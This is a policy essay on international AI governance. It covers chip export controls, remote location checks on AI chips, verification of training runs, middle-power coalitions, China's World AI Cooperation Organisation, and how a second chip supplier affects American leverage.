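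*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, is best known for its discussion of deterrence between great powers, but it also proposes a nonproliferation plan to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. Hendrycks and his colleagues reason that powerful AI could help a small group make a biological weapon, that building such AI takes advanced chips, and that chips, like enriched uranium, are physical goods from a few suppliers. They want governments to track every high-end chip, license sales and resales, and send inspectors. Future chips could check their own location and stop working if smuggled. They also recommend guarding model weights against theft and building safeguards into the models. They expect China to share these goals because terrorists threaten it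 too.

The comparison with uranium fails once a developer publishes a model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on one server with eight H100s. The November 2026 rule starts to apply at 95 such servers, and it is hard to imagine a chip control that would keep a determined group from renting a single server.

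Defenders of the plan reply that chip controls would still limit how many copies of a model a group could run. That matters for cyberattacks, but one good weapon design might be enough for a biological attack. Defenders also say governments could require developers to keep the most dangerous models private. This would help, but it means regulating developers, which controls on chip buyers cannot replace. The plan also needs Chinese cooperation, which is harder to get while most American chip rules exist to hold China back.

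### Checking where a chip is and what it does

Both proposals would be easier to enforce if governments could locate chips remotely. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne describe a cheap method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in China, since even the southern island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in.

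A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a poor connection can cause the same delay. A thief who extracted the chip's key could also answer from another machine. The greater weakness is that a location check does not detect whether the chip is being rented out.

The parties to a safety agreement would also need to know what the chips were used for. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), suggests that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of how it trained the model. The inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check that the record matched the snapshots, and could then tell whether the developer had broken an agreed limit. This would show how the chips were used much better than a list of customers does, but it requires far more access than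 any chip buyer has granted.

Buyers may worry most about who controls the checks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shut-off functions in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that they had any "kill switches". A Brazilian ministry could also worry that a foreign agency might turn off its computers. Engineers can build a location check without a shut-off, and an international body could run the servers that do the timing. But Hendrycks and his colleagues want the shut-off too, and making it more useful to Washington would also make the chip riskier to buy.

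### Could middle powers start an agreement?

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes that a group of middle powers ban the most dangerous AI research at home and let members verify one another's compliance. The group would then restrict trade with countries that stay outside, starting with what AI developers need. Each new member would make staying out more expensive, until even the United States and China preferred to join. This pressure is much like that of secondary sanctions, except that a coalition applies it instead of a superpower.

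The plan is weakest at the beginning, when the group is small. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make equipment or memory that AI developers cannot easily replace, but all three rely on American protection. India and Brazil have large markets to offer but would be exposed to retaliation. Brazil's experience is mildly encouraging, since its total exports reached a record in the year Trump imposed his 50 per cent tariff. Still, a smaller start seems more plausible. Governments could exchange reports of serious AI incidents without having to control any chips. Brazil's bill and India's guidelines both propose collecting such reports.

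### China's alternative

China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) confirms that Brazil was one of them. Indonesia also signed. Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July. In November, China became the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), so the organisation is still at an early stage.

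The World AI Cooperation Organisation's official purpose is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". China's summary of the agreement mentions no duty to test models or report accidents, so members do not appear to have promised more on safety than they did in New Delhi. Developing countries get a place in the organisation, which China presents as open to all. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts it with an American approach centred on export controls.

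The American rules help China make that case, even if they have not caused anyone to join. Brazil and Indonesia signed four months before BIS listed them as diversion risks. There is also little reason to think BIS listed them for signing, since it listed Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, at the same time.

In May 2026 the leaders of the United States and China agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS. A month later, The Next Web (2026) reported that few details had emerged. If the two countries did agree on safety rules, India and Brazil would have to decide whether to join, as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they rejected partly because other countries had reserved privileges for themselves in it.

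So far China's most useful offer is its open-weight models, which appeal to Brazil for the same reasons they appeal to India. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model closely, but users can train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it if someone discovers a danger. A serious safety agreement would therefore require China to accept that some weights should stay private.

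China may be moving that way for reasons of its own. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so a Brazilian state company could still download today's open models. But a Chinese supplier might need Beijing's approval to install a restricted model in the company's own data centre. Governments that worry about sovereignty tend to want that kind of installation.

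China has also claimed authority over foreign-made goods. In October 2025 it announced that certain rare-earth products made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. A $10,000 batch of magnets containing $10 worth of Chinese rare earths would have met that threshold. The American de minimis limit is 25 per cent for most destinations. Beijing suspended the rule a month later, in the same truce that suspended the American Affiliates Rule, but buyers who turned to China to escape extraterritorial controls would have noticed that China was prepared to impose its own.

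### What a second supplier does to American leverage

A government will accept an American condition if American chips, minus the cost of the condition, are still worth more to it than the best alternative. Suppose, using invented figures, that Nvidia's chips are worth $1 billion a year to a country and the Huawei chips it could get are worth $300 million. It should be willing to accept conditions that cost it up to $700 million a year. If Huawei's offer becomes worth $800 million, that limit falls to $200 million. Huawei's output therefore matters more to American leverage than the Shanghai organisation does, because joining the organisation does not give a country chips.

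Huawei still has few chips to export, so Washington has strong leverage over anyone who wants to train a large model. It has less leverage over countries that only want to use AI, because they need fewer chips and can choose a Chinese model, although many will run it on Nvidia's hardware.

A country's decision also depends on which conditions Washington sets. Testing large models and reporting accidents might cost the country in the example $20 million a year, which it would accept under either limit. Giving up Chinese suppliers and customers might cost $400 million, which it would refuse once Huawei had improved. If Washington insisted on both, the country would then reject the safety rules too. The draft letter of August 2026, which warned partners not to join the Shanghai organisation, suggests that American officials care more about the second demand. But a country can belong to that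 organisation and still let inspectors into its data centres, and a safety agreement would need some countries to do both.
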